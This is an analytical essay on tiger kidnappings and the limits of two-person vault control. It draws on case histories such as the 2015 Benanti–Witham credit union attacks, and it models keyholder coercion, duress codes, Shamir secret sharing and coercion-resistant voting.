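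Four attacks in 2015 are more informative, because the same two men carried them out but colleagues responded in different ways. Michael Benanti and Brian Witham met in federal prison and later worked together at a struggling company that provided financial services to prisoners. Most of what follows comes from Witham's plea agreement, as reported in a second article by CU Times (2016).

The first attack, in February, was on Achieve Financial Credit Union in Connecticut. The two men held its chief financial officer, Matthew Yussman, and his mother overnight, taped a fake bomb to his body and told him there was another in his mother's bedroom. Yussman then telephoned the chief executive and, pleading for his own life, asked him to clear and close the branch, meet him there with the vault combination, and not call the police.

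The chief executive told the branch manager to get the staff out, and dialled 911. Katersky (2015), in *911 Audio of Bizarre Connecticut Robbery Attempt With Fake Explosives Released*, thought the chief executive sounded remarkably calm. Police surrounded Yussman's car outside the branch, and Benanti and Witham gave up and fled without any money. Yussman's mother was safe. Yussman, who trained the credit union's staff in security, did not resent the call and later told CU Times that the chief executive had known what to do.

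The police then treated Yussman as a suspect. He stood for hours in the February cold, stripped to the waist, while the bomb squad worked. After treatment for hypothermia, he failed a lie detector test. The credit union suspended him on full pay for about three months while state regulators audited his work. He waited about a year for Witham's plea to clear his name.

The next target was Y-12 Federal Credit Union in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in April. The captors seized the chief executive, his wife and their teenage son, and threatened to mutilate his wife if he was not back within 20 minutes. At the credit union, he told his employees about the hostages in a handwritten note. The police found out, and they stopped him on his way back with more than $200,000 in a bag. The captors abandoned the plan and left his wife and son tied up in a car, unharmed.

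CU Times (2015) first reported that the kidnappers gave up because he took longer than they expected. According to later court documents, they gave up because the police had stopped him. Both accounts may well describe the same event, since the stop would have delayed him.

In July the pair went to the Knoxville home of a SmartBank employee and took him, his wife and their baby to his branch. He was a first vice-president and commercial lending officer, according to Huotari (2016), in *Suspect in bank extortion, carjacking plots could face mandatory minimum of 142*. He came out with $195,000 and handed it over. The robbers drove off with his wife and baby and released them a little later, and his wife called 911 from a nearby business.

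How he got the money is not publicly known. The FBI's account left it unclear, according to Tan (2015), in *Tennessee Bank Worker Forced to Rob Branch After Family Kidnapped, FBI Says*. In BBoyd's thread, one banker asked how a single employee could get into a vault that ought to be under dual control. Another guessed that he had told his staff to let him do it for the sake of his family. If so, SmartBank would be a case of sympathy, authority, or both.

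The outcomes at SmartBank and Y-12 seem to have depended on when the police found out, rather than on the vault rules. In both cases a senior employee left the building with about $200,000. At Y-12 the police knew in time to stop him before he reached the captors, but at SmartBank, as far as the reports show, nobody had called the police by the time the robbers had the money.

The last attack, in October, was on Northeast Community Credit Union in Elizabethton, Tennessee. The men seized a teller and her three-year-old son in her driveway, drove them to the credit union and sent her in with a bag. She begged her supervisor to help her get into the vault, but the supervisor refused. The teller ran back to the car and pleaded for their lives. Benanti drove them away and let them go unharmed. It is unclear whether a rule required the supervisor to refuse.

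Police caught both men in North Carolina in November 2015. Witham pleaded guilty in March 2016. A jury in Knoxville convicted Benanti in February 2017 of charges including conspiracy, armed bank extortion, kidnapping and carjacking. That July the judge gave him four consecutive life sentences plus 155 years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, *Michael Anthony Benanti Sentenced to Serve Four Consecutive Life Sentences Plus 155*, 2017). Benanti still denied taking part, and in a statement quoted in *Extortionist who terrorized families gets 4 life terms* (North and Hoar, 2017), he accused Witham of perjury. The dispute is about who the second man was, so it gives little reason to doubt how the credit unions' staff behaved.

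Rank may have mattered in these four cases. At Y-12 and SmartBank the coerced employee was senior, and cash left the building. At Achieve and Northeast Community the coerced employee had to ask a superior, who called the police in one case and refused in the other. The Bank of Ireland robbery doesn't fit this pattern, because a junior employee got all the help he needed. Five cases are too few to establish the pattern anyway, but people plausibly find it harder to refuse their own boss. Giving the second key to someone who does not report to the first keyholder takes little effort, so it seems worth doing even on weak evidence.

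### The cases side by side

These cases are not a fair sample of attacks on two-person rules. The Bank of Ireland and Securitas robberies are famous because the sums were so large, and the failed attempts became news because of the bombs and hostages. Bankers also keep many of the details private. When the forum user described the 2005 attack, another user suggested moving the discussion to a private forum, which already had a full account. The sample also leaves out attacks that a second key deterred.

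Success rates depend heavily on the cases counted. Benanti and Witham got money in one of their four hostage attacks, whereas 21 of the 25 attempts that Belgian police counted in 2005 succeeded. Neither figure measures how well dual control works, because neither set of cases includes a record of which targets had it.

The four failed attempts, at Wells Fargo, Achieve, Y-12 and Northeast Community, also don't show that refusing or calling the police is safe for the hostages. No hostage suffered serious physical injury in any of them, but if one failed attempt in five ended with a hostage's death (again an invented figure), four in a row would still end without a death about 41% of the time. The same two men made three of the four attempts, and they may have been less willing to kill than other gangs.

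The table leaves out the Clarks Summit robbery because it is unclear whether the robbers needed help from anyone besides the people they held at gunpoint.

| Case | Who the captors seized | Who else had to cooperate | Why they did, or did not | What would have had to differ for the opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, Los Angeles, 1992 | Branch manager, his wife and three children | Unclear | The question never arose, because the manager called the police | The manager keeping silent and taking the cash |
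| US credit union, 2005 (unconfirmed; outcome unknown) | Vice-president and her daughters, then staff as they arrived | The employee with the second half of the combination | The captors waited and seized that employee too | The second keyholder working at another site, or learning of the danger before coming in |
| Securitas, Tonbridge, 2006 | Depot manager, his wife and child | Control room operator, then the night staff | The manager's rank and a police uniform, then guns | The operator checking with someone outside the depot before opening the door |
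| Bank of Ireland, Dublin, 2009 | Junior employee, his girlfriend, her mother and a child | Colleagues in the cash centre | Sympathy, after seeing a photograph of the hostages | A colleague calling the police before the money left, or colleagues being unable to release so much |
| Achieve Financial, Connecticut, 2015 | Chief financial officer and his mother | Chief executive, who could supply the vault combination | He called the police instead | The chief executive bringing the combination as asked |
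| Y-12, Tennessee, 2015 | Chief executive, his wife and son | Probably branch staff | Their chief executive told them about the hostages, but the police found out too | Nobody alerting the police in time |
| SmartBank, Tennessee, 2015 | First vice-president, his wife and baby | Unclear | Unclear | Colleagues withholding the cash, or the police knowing before the handover |
| Northeast Community, Tennessee, 2015 | Teller and her son | Supervisor | The supervisor refused | The supervisor giving in to the teller's pleas |

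## How much harder does each extra keyholder make the attack?

Each extra keyholder makes a tiger kidnapping somewhat less likely to succeed and somewhat increases the resources it requires. That is probably enough to deter a gang that wants a modest sum, but not one that expects tens of millions. The size of the effect depends mainly on whether each extra household gives someone another chance to notice the gang, and on whether unthreatened colleagues would help a coerced keyholder anyway.

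A small model helps show how much harder each extra keyholder makes the attack. All its probabilities and costs are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. It also leaves out the chance that a coerced person secretly signals for help.

### Seizing every keyholder

Suppose a gang has a 0.8 probability of seizing one keyholder's household and escaping notice until it has the asset. If the rule requires two keyholders and the seizures are independent, the gang succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For k keyholders the probability is 0.8^k, or 0.51 for three and 0.33 for five. Each extra keyholder therefore cuts the gang's chance of success by a fifth, whereas the second keyholder in the earlier example of dishonest staff cut the risk a hundredfold.

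The starting figure of 0.8 is at least plausible. Reinstedt and Westbury found that three-quarters of the coercion attempts in their data succeeded, and the Belgian count for 2005 gives 84%. But both are success rates for whole attacks, some of which may have needed more than one keyholder. Reinstedt and Westbury's American figure also rests on only eight cases, so the true rate could be from about 35% to 97%.

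Independence is the more doubtful assumption. It is reasonable if the danger to the gang comes from each household separately, such as a neighbour who sees something odd or a relative who walks in. But some of the danger may come from the gang itself, since an informer who tips off the police ruins the whole plan. A gang with no informer and a well-practised method may get into the fifth home as easily as the first. If all the risk is of this shared kind, the probability of success stays at 0.8 however many households the gang seizes. If the risk is split evenly between the two kinds, an attack on five households succeeds with probability 0.51, the same as an attack on three under full independence.

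Safety researchers call this a common-mode problem, meaning that one cause defeats several safeguards at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a summary of Scott Sagan's paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, lists it first among his arguments for why extra security forces at nuclear sites may reduce security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including this one.

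### Seizing one keyholder and persuading the rest

The robberies in Dublin and Tonbridge suggest an easier method, in which the gang seizes one person and relies on that person's colleagues to comply. If each colleague complies with probability 0.7, the gang succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 against a quorum of two, and 0.39 against a quorum of three. If each colleague complies with probability 0.05, the gang's chance against a quorum of two falls to 0.04.

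| Keyholders needed | Seize all, independent risks | Seize all, one shared risk | Seize one, colleagues comply at 0.7 | Seize one, colleagues comply at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.000005 |

The last column makes dual control look more effective than it is, because the gang can choose its route. If it knows that colleagues will refuse, it can seize both households and still succeed with probability 0.64. Colleagues' refusal therefore protects the asset completely only against gangs that can't seize a second household.

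The table also assumes that a colleague is equally likely to comply whatever the size of the quorum. In *The Other Insiders*, a talk at Sandia National Laboratories, Applegate (2014) hypothesized that dividing control among more people protects against willing insiders but increases vulnerability to coercion. One possible reason is that someone who holds a fifth of a code may wonder how much their part matters. Sagan lists a similar problem, social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others to be vigilant. Applegate planned to test the idea with a survey comparing one-, two- and five-person control under threats ranging from injury to the death of a family member, but the talk gave no results.

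The hypothesis is plausible for individual keyholders, but it holds for the vault as a whole only if the effect is quite strong. For a gang that relies on persuasion to do better against five keyholders than against two, each colleague's chance of complying would have to rise from 0.7 to about 0.92. If the rise is smaller, the extra keyholders still make the attack harder, though by less than the table suggests.

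### When the attack pays

An attack pays when the probability of success multiplied by the value of the asset exceeds the cost to the gang. Suppose that each household costs the gang £100,000, counting guards, vehicles, weeks of watching and the risk of prison, and that each seizure independently has an 80% chance of success. If every seizure must succeed, the break-even value is £125,000 with one keyholder, £312,500 with two, about £1.5 million with five and about £9.3 million with ten. The £26.5 million taken from the Northern Bank and the £53 million taken in Tonbridge both exceed the break-even value for ten households.

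If one keyholder can persuade the other to comply, the gang has to pay for seizing only one household. With a 0.7 probability that the colleague complies, an attack on a two-person vault breaks even at about £179,000. If colleagues almost always refuse, the gang has to seize both households, and the break-even value goes back up to £312,500. A bank branch with £250,000 in its safe falls between these values, so it gains a good deal from staff who would refuse. A national cash centre gains much less because it holds far more than either amount.

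On the same numbers, once the vault holds over £1.25 million, a gang makes more by seizing both keyholders than by seizing one and persuading the other. The Northern Bank gang seized both, but the gangs in Dublin and Tonbridge each took only one employee's household, for sums much larger than £1.25 million. They may have expected colleagues to give in more than 80% of the time, in which case persuasion is both cheaper and more likely to work than seizing both.

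Real gangs seem to spend very little compared with what they steal. Lafleur and colleagues made rough estimates of both amounts for most of the 23 heists they studied and found a median outlay of $750. The amount stolen or targeted was at least 110 times the outlay in each of these cases, and the median ratio was 39,000. These were unusually large heists, so the ratios would be lower for ordinary robberies. But when the return is that high, spending on a second house and a second van hardly matters compared with the gang's own risk of prison or death.

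A valuable asset also attracts richer attackers. In *Two-Person Control*, a history of the practice, Pedersen (2017) points out that a petty thief has neither the resources of a state nor the will to spend them. An intelligence service could probably pay to hold extra households hostage much more easily than a criminal gang could, and its staff might face little risk of prison.

Some stolen assets keep producing value long after the theft. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter a group of insiders from leaking a secret. If the leak is worth v in every future period, and the group values each period's gain at a fraction δ of the previous one, the penalty must be at least v/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.95, this is 20 times the penalty needed for a leak that yields v only once. A stolen copy of model weights could be such an asset for as long as the model stays useful.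 But thieves may not be able to capture an asset's full value. *TEE-BFT* (2025), a model of collusion among cloud providers, therefore distinguishes an asset's value from the amount colluders can extract. Colluders who could see secret stock-market trades, for example, would need to keep that access for a long time to extract anything near the value of the market.

Both papers model willing insiders, whom penalties deter well. In *TEE-BFT*, each provider that joins the plot risks its own penalty, so a larger quorum puts more at stake. A coerced keyholder joins without being paid, and the threat of dismissal means little to someone whose child is a hostage, so the gang pays only for the people who guard the family.

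### More hostages, or more ways to fail?

A few days after the Tonbridge robbery, readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Kent Robbery* (2006) argued in the comments about the value of extra keyholders. Schneier thought that little could really protect against such attacks, but that designers should make sure one person can't subvert the system. One commenter, Probitas, replied that if more people had to take part, the gang would simply seize more innocent people. Another, Dido Sevilla, answered that threatening two people at once without detection is much harder than threatening one. The gang needs more accomplices, so each gets a smaller share and the leaders must trust more people.

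Sevilla is right when the sum is modest and the risks are largely separate. Some evidence supports the point about trust. Reinstedt and Westbury list 13 failed crimes, four of which failed because police or an informant had learned of the plan or infiltrated it. In two of the five failures in the Sandia study, police had advance intelligence and ambushed the crew. Crews in that study averaged 6.4 people, so gangs able to hold five households at once are probably rare.

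The argument about shares is weaker because it holds only for a gang that has already settled on one vault, and a larger gang can choose a richer one. In Reinstedt and Westbury's data, crews of up to three people took an average of $1.4 million and crews of eight or more took $3.7 million, with no clear trend in the amount per person.

Probitas is right when the vault holds so much that the gang will seize any number of households to get it, or when the main risk is common to all the seizures. The comment also points to a harm that the attacker's calculation leaves out. If the gang attacks anyway, a five-person rule puts five families in danger instead of one. Extra keyholders protect families only by deterring the attack, so adding them to guard something extremely valuable could leave staff worse off.

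### Adding people to the pool

Adding keyholders without raising the number who must act makes coercion easier. Suppose a gang can easily reach each keyholder with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Under a strict two-person rule (2-of-2), the probability that it can easily reach both is 0.04. If any two of ten keyholders are enough, the probability that it can easily reach at least two is 0.62. Raising the quorum to three of ten lowers the probability to 0.32, and the quorum must rise to five of ten before the probability falls to 0.03, slightly below that of the strict two-person rule.

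A larger pool also contains more people who might sell information or let it slip. Bunn and Sagan give a similar warning about guards, who were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the best quorum by weighing the risk of theft against the risk that the owner can't assemble enough signatures. They treat rules with the same ratio as equivalent, such as 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, but accept that these may differ in practice. Under the model here, the probability that a gang finds enough people within reach is 0.10 for 2-of-3 and 0.02 for 4-of-6, so the number of people the gang must control matters as well as the ratio.

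By the same arithmetic, large quorums drawn from large pools work better. If each keyholder is available 90% of the time, the bank can't open a 2-of-2 vault 19% of the times it needs to. With a 5-of-10 vault, that would happen about once in 7,000 times, with about the same exposure to coercion. However, five people have to take part in every opening, which may be acceptable for something opened once a month but intolerable for a till.

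A quorum close to the full pool makes it easier to lock everyone out. *ETHTID* (2021), a design for a council that jointly holds a secret key, notes that a high threshold makes bribery harder but means the council can lose fewer members before it loses the key. An attacker could coerce members to withhold or destroy their shares. Under a 9-of-10 rule, coercing two keyholders would be enough.

Ray and Saraswathi also find that anything that makes signing easier for the owner justifies a higher threshold. This finding relies on their assumption that the owner's access and the attacker's access are independent. In a tiger kidnapping, the attacker uses the keyholder's own access, so a system that lets staff approve from home at night also makes approval easier for an attacker holding them there.

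### What secret sharing proves

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a digital key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it and any k − 1 learn nothing about it. For a quorum of two, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line that starts at height 7. Each keyholder gets one point on the line, at height 10 after one step, 13 after two or 16 after three. Any two keyholders can draw the line through their points and trace it back to 7, but one point alone leaves every possible starting height equally likely. The real scheme uses remainders after division by a prime number, which makes the starting heights exactly equally likely. For a quorum of k, a random curve of degree k − 1 replaces the line.

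The proof is sound, but it covers only what someone can work out from fewer than k shares. It makes no difference whether people gave up their shares freely or at gunpoint, and a gang with k of them has the key. Shamir was thinking of disloyalty. In his example, a company needs three executives to sign each cheque, so an "unfaithful executive" would need two accomplices. He thought the scheme ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that hardly fits two colleagues in a cash centre who know each other's children.

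The scheme also lets an organisation issue fresh shares without changing the secret, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen in January with another stolen in June. This helps against slow theft, but not against a gang that seizes everyone on the same night. Shamir suggested giving senior people more shares, so that a company president with three could sign alone. A gang that can reach the president then has to coerce only one person instead of three.

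### Secret and randomly drawn approvers

One of Schneier's commenters, Nightstalker, proposed that a bank should advertise that nobody can open the vault alone, and that the person who must approve is somewhere else and unknown to robbers. Publicising the rule while hiding the name makes sense, because a rule deters only gangs that know about it. But names are hard to keep secret from insiders. Before robbers took £26 million in gold from the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an employee told them which two guards held the keys and combinations, according to Pedersen. Another drawback of secrecy is that a hostage who doesn't know the approver's name can't prove it.

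Drawing the approvers at random is better, because it works even if the gang knows everyone in the pool. If any two of ten keyholders may approve, a gang that holds two can open the vault. If a computer instead draws two of the ten when someone asks to open the vault, a gang holding two has a 1 in 45 chance of having the right pair. Holding five raises the chance only to 22%, and seizing each extra household gives somebody another chance to notice. If the gang has an independent 0.8 chance of holding each household undetected, its overall chance of success never exceeds about 0.11, however many households it seizes, compared with 0.64 when any two keyholders may approve.

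This protection works only if the draw comes late and nobody can repeat it freely. Approvers are sometimes asleep or on a plane, so the system has to allow some redraws. But a gang holding two of the ten would have an even chance of getting that pair within 31 draws, so a sensible system would limit redraws and treat repeated requests as an alarm. The computer that makes the draw also needs protection, since anyone who can rig it can choose the approvers.

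Drawing approvers at random does not make them less likely to give in out of sympathy. If a coerced employee makes the request and then begs both of the approvers drawn to agree, the gang succeeds with probability 0.39 when each colleague complies with probability 0.7, and 0.002 when each complies with probability 0.05.

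## Do duress codes work?

A duress code can alert people outside without the captors noticing, but it usually doesn't keep the vault shut, and a keyholder whose family is in danger may sensibly decide not to use it. Nobody has good data on how often keyholders use duress codes. The model in the previous section left out secret signals. Adding them helps the defenders, but how much depends mostly on what happens after the alarm.

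### A second valid code

Suppose a cashier has a normal code and a duress code for a safe. Either code opens it with the same lights and sounds, so a captor watching her sees only a safe opening. The duress code also sends a message to a control room or monitoring company, identifying the safe and the cashier, and the monitor alerts the police.

Some door and burglar alarms work the same way. An employee who arrives at gunpoint enters the duress code, which turns off the alarm and silences the keypad. The alarm company then reports a hostage situation to the police, often without phoning the premises first, according to the False Alarm Reduction Association (FARA, 2019), whose members mostly work for public agencies that deal with false alarms. On a computer, the user types a duress password at the ordinary login screen.

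A duress code can also be a phrase, such as an ordinary-sounding remark agreed between a manager and a control room. Some organisations may prefer to reverse the rule, so that anyone who is safe must include an agreed word and leaving it out raises the alarm. This still works when a frightened person's mind goes blank, but it also causes a false alarm whenever someone who is safe forgets the word.

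A system that receives a duress code can open normally, delay the opening, show a decoy, or lock everyone out. To delay, it might pretend to have a fault. A decoy can be something such as false records or, for cryptocurrency, a wallet holding a small part of the owner's money. *Session* (2020), a paper on an encrypted messaging app, describes a duress code that wipes the app's data and makes it seem that there never was any. Bandie, in *pam_panic*, describes a Linux login module that destroys the keys to an encrypted disk when someone enters a special password.

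| What the duress code does | What the captors see | What it may achieve | Main weakness when there are hostages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens and sends a silent alarm | A normal opening | A rescue or an arrest | The asset leaves unless help comes in time |
| Delays the opening | A wait or a fault | More time for the police | The wait gives the code away unless the normal code causes it too |
| Shows a decoy | False or limited contents | Protection of the real asset for a while | The captors can check what they have before they free anyone |
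| Locks out or erases | A refusal, or nothing there | Protection of the asset | The captors may punish the keyholder or the hostages |

Only a normal opening gives the captors what they came for, so it is probably the safest of the four for hostages. Erasing makes little sense for a vault, and it suits data only if the owner has another copy. It also probably would not convince captors who seized an employee because they know what he can access.

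### When the captors know about the code

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) is the best-known analysis. It defines a panic password as a covert message that something is wrong, sent over a channel that an attacker is watching. The paper assumes a strong attacker who knows how the system works, though not the codes themselves. He can watch what his victim types and make her log in again with a different code. He can also make her write down all her codes and pick one at random, so that she can't choose which one to use.

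A gang probably knows the scheme, since the Northern Bank gang knew even about McMullan's kidnap lecture. The attacker can also threaten to punish the victim for giving a wrong code. If the system behaves visibly differently after a duress code, he can carry out the threat. Even if it doesn't, he may persuade the victim that he can tell which code was used.

Suppose a cashier has one normal code and one duress code. If the duress code sends a silent alarm, making her enter both codes doesn't help the captor, because he can't cancel the alarm. His best option is to pick one of the two at random, which avoids the alarm half the time. With three duress codes and one normal one, he would avoid it only a quarter of the time, but she would have to remember four codes.

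The same two codes fail badly if the duress code releases marked banknotes or a decoy, because the captor then needs only one genuine opening. He makes her use both codes, takes both sets of notes and sorts them later.

Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account for a while whenever someone enters two different codes within a set period, in either order. If only a duress code triggered the lock, the captor could threaten to hurt the victim if the account locked. Under their rule, he can use one code before a different one locks the account, and he can't tell from the lock which code he used first. But the rule fails if he knows that she logged in normally a short time before, since a lock would then show that her latest code was the duress code. It also depends on the captor having to leave before the lock ends. A robber at a cash machine has to leave soon, but a gang holding a family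 overnight may not.

A keyholder facing an attacker who can wait needs a practically endless supply of duress codes. Treating every wrong password as a duress code is one way to provide this, but then every typing mistake raises an alarm. If staff mistype one entry in 50 (an invented figure), a site with 200 entries a day would average four false alarms a day.

Clark and Hengartner proposed a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words would act as a duress code. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 2⁷³ combinations. Most typing mistakes should produce something that isn't a word, which the system rejects, but Clark and Hengartner had not measured how often this would happen.

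Even this scheme has trouble with decoys. A captor who forces two logins and sees two different sets of records knows that at least one is false, so he can keep demanding new codes. The system would need an unlimited supply of convincing false records, a problem Clark and Hengartner left open. They also warned that a captor could bypass the duress code by forcing the keyholder to reset her password. For serious uses, they saw no alternative to having people set and reset their codes in person, somewhere free of coercion.

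In a tiger kidnapping, the gang often sends the employee in alone, as it did at the Northern Bank, so nobody from the gang is watching the keypad. This makes the defenders' job easier than this analysis assumes, but the hostages make it much harder. A gang holding a family 20 miles away can still hurt them after a silent alarm has gone off, and the keyholder knows this, even though Clark and Hengartner count the alarm as a success when the attacker can't get away in time.

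### Two keyholders, one of whom cooperates

A gang that has seized two keyholders can compare what they say. If one is too frightened to lie, he may explain how the duress codes work and what a normal opening looks like, which makes it more dangerous for the other to use her code. This is a realistic worry because the Northern Bank gang questioned the bank's two keyholders separately.

In *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators* (2010), Stefanov and Atallah set out to solve this problem for computer systems. They required that an attacker with several victims be unable to tell which ones are cooperating, and that a typing mistake be unlikely to send a duress signal. They argued that existing techniques fell short, and they built a system that works for any number of administrators and can be added to an existing login system.

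These requirements also seem right for a two-person vault. If both keyholders have duress codes, one who is brave enough to use hers can raise the alarm, provided that her frightened colleague can't expose her.

### Why the secret has to come first

Research on online voting has produced the most careful definitions of coercion resistance, because someone can stand behind a voter at home and tell her what to click. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) uses a two-part definition. A coerced voter must have a strategy that gets her own choice counted with very high probability, and the coercer must be unable, except with some small probability, to tell whether she followed that strategy or obeyed him.

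A duress code that opens the vault passes the first part only if the keyholder's goal is to raise the alarm, not to protect the money. Whether it passes the second part depends on how long the captors can watch. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a voting system that keeps votes sealed until the end, and acknowledges that a coercer who waits until then learns whether the voter obeyed. Similarly, a gang that keeps its hostages until it has counted the money learns whether the keyholder obeyed, so a decoy may protect the real asset for only a few hours.

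Many voting systems let people vote again once the coercer has left. A coercer can defeat this by arriving just before the polls close. The Loki protocol, proposed in 2024, was meant to prevent this last-minute coercion without giving voters a secret credential to store and hide. Each voter's record mixes her own ballots with dummy ballots from a trusted server. When she votes freely, she includes a list of the earlier ballots she cast freely. Under coercion she gives a false list, and the server ignores the ballot she sends with it.

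Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer can defeat this by guessing the true list, especially early in an election. For example, a record of three ballots allows at most eight lists. They supported the attack with data from Estonian elections. They also found that a coercer who orders someone not to vote can tell whether she obeyed.

They then proved more generally that no such system, including any of the well-known designs, can resist last-minute coercion unless the voter and the election authority agree on a secret beforehand. Roughly, without that secret, a coercer who has taken over can send anything the free voter could have sent, so the authority cannot tell them apart. Adding secret credentials to Loki repaired it but required more trust in the authorities.

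The proof is about voting, but its reasoning applies fairly well to vaults. A kidnapped manager can try to improvise a warning, perhaps with an odd tone of voice or an unusual name for a colleague, but the control room may miss it or put it down to tiredness. The control room can rely on a signal only if it was agreed before the kidnapping and the captors cannot work it out from the manager's records or past behaviour.

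### Remembering the code and daring to use it

There is little evidence on whether frightened people can remember a code they almost never use. Illinois's banking regulator thought that a robbery victim might struggle to remember even her normal PIN, which is plausible but was not an experimental finding.

In *Investigation of the Effect of Fear and Stress on Password Choice*, Fordyce, Green and Groß (2020) showed 34 people a frightening film clip and put 50 others through stressful tasks. They found no significant effect of either on the strength of the passwords that people then chose. We can't learn much from this study about duress codes, because choosing a new password is different from recalling an old one, and watching a clip from *The Silence of the Lambs* is much less frightening than having armed men in the house.

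The most thorough official review is the US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010). Congress had told the commission to study emergency PINs, which customers would enter at a cash machine to call the police. In the best-known version, spread by rumour, the customer types her PIN backwards. The commission's staff found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN, so there were no results to study. Nine years later, PolitiFact (2019) was still rating the rumour false. The manufacturer Diebold Nixdorf has since told 10TV that it knows of no maker that has installed the technology.

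The banks had several objections. Bank of America said some customers had PINs of up to 12 digits, which are hard to reverse under stress. Wells Fargo worried that customers might stall in the hope that the police would come, and said complying was safest. Diebold, an ATM manufacturer, said banks feared that customers would fumble the code and get hurt. The FTC found no evidence for or against this danger. These opinions deserve only modest weight because they came from companies that had never tried the technology and would have had to pay for it. However, Kansas banks also turned down one inventor's offer of a free trial.

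The FTC also doubted that the police would arrive in time. In 2006 they reached about 26% of reported robberies within five minutes and another 39% within six to ten. That is too slow for most robberies at cash machines, but much less of a problem in a tiger kidnapping. The Tonbridge raid lasted 66 minutes, and the Northern Bank gang controlled its keyholders for a day.

Employers can also train keyholders, unlike bank customers. FARA's *Duress Hold Up and Panic Alarms* (2024) advises against duress alarms for the general public but makes an exception for people who look after large sums or very valuable goods. It adds that using the alarms well takes special training and frequent drills. The inventor who approached the Kansas banks told the FTC that cash machines already had an emergency code for the employees who load them. If he was right, the industry had accepted emergency codes for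 trained staff while rejecting them for customers.

Training can help a keyholder remember a duress code, but using it may still be a bad idea. Suppose she believes that a patrol car will pull up outside the bank ten minutes after she enters the code, and the gang has told her that her husband will die if the police come. Using the code might save the bank's money, but it would put her husband in more danger, so she would be right to enter her normal code. In the kidnappings described above, the people known to have alerted the police did so by telephone, usually from somewhere the captors couldn't hear them. None of the accounts mentions a duress code.

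Even so, when each person has a modest chance of signaling, the chance of at least one signal rises with the number of people a gang has to coerce. If each coerced person signals with probability 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that neither of two signals is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one signal is 0.51. With three people it is 0.66, and with five it is 0.83.

In the earlier model, a gang that tries to seize two households succeeds with probability 0.64. If at least one keyholder signals in 51% of cases, and the response stops half of the thefts that are signalled, the gang's chance of success falls to about 0.48. With a single keyholder, under the same assumptions, the chance falls only from 0.80 to 0.68.

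This calculation assumes that the two people decide independently. They may not if each one's family depends on the other's silence, as at the Northern Bank. If having a second family at stake lowers each person's chance of signalling from 0.3 to about 0.16, the chance that at least one of them raises the alarm is about 0.3, the same as with a single keyholder.

### False alarms

If staff at a site enter 200 codes a day and one entry in 10,000 is a duress code entered by mistake, the site will average 0.02 false alarms a day, or about seven a year.

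Even with only seven false alarms a year, nearly every alarm would be false. If a gang coerces somebody at the site once in 50 years, and that person signals with probability 0.3, there will be one genuine signal about every 170 years, or one for roughly every 1,200 false alarms. People who have answered many false alarms and no real ones will probably stop hurrying.

Real alarm systems have done badly too. In the early 1990s Wells Fargo put emergency buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California. It told the FTC that the trial produced 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them genuine, and that the police asked for the buttons to be removed. *False Hold-up Alarms*, a notice from the UK's National Security Inspectorate, reports that Essex Police received 163 false hold-up alarms and nine genuine ones over two months in 2015–16. Users or their staff caused 66 of the false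 alarms, and another 53 had no known cause or were blamed on a system fault. Neither set of figures gives a rate for duress codes, because the figures cover buttons as well as any codes, and robberies are more common than tiger kidnappings.

How well a duress code works depends partly on the code chosen. Hamilton Police, in Ontario, report that users often mix up the digits of their password and send a silent duress signal without knowing that their system has one. They recommend a dedicated duress code over one that reverses the last two digits of the normal code. A code based on the normal one is easier to remember under stress, but also easier to enter by accident. Staff who drill regularly can probably remember and use a separate code.

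Mistakes with silent alarms are dangerous as well as annoying. An employee who enters the duress code by mistake doesn't know that armed police are on their way, and the police expect to find hostage-takers. Frequent false alarms could also defeat the purpose of a duress code, because police forces may respond to them by giving alarm calls a low priority, an option the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes.

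### Reading coercion from the body

Some researchers have tried to remove the keyholder's decision by building systems that do not work for a frightened person. In *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance*, Gupta and Gao (2010) generated a digital key from the user's voice and the electrical conductance of the user's skin, which rises with stress. The argument is that attackers will have no reason to threaten anyone if they know that threats make the key impossible to produce.

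The researchers recruited 43 people aged 18 to 30, four of whom pulled off their sensors when they became nervous. The other 39 watched a horror film while listening to a fake heartbeat that sped up. Later, the researchers warned them not to press a certain key on a computer, then made the computer crash and accused them of pressing it. Some apologised, and some falsely confessed.

With one choice of settings, skin conductance alone wrongly accepted 3.2% of the stressed samples from the second experiment and wrongly rejected 2.2% of the calm ones. A system that combined skin conductance with voice accepted 6% to 22% of attempts it should have refused and rejected up to 4.5% of calm attempts.

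At the site with 200 entries a day, a rejection rate of 2.2% would turn away about four calm employees every day, or 1,600 a year, compared with seven false alarms from duress codes. The calm participants were sitting in a quiet room at a controlled temperature. Gupta and Gao did not test people who were happy, angry or sad, but expected more false rejections among them. They also acknowledged that skin creams and sedatives could interfere with the measurement.

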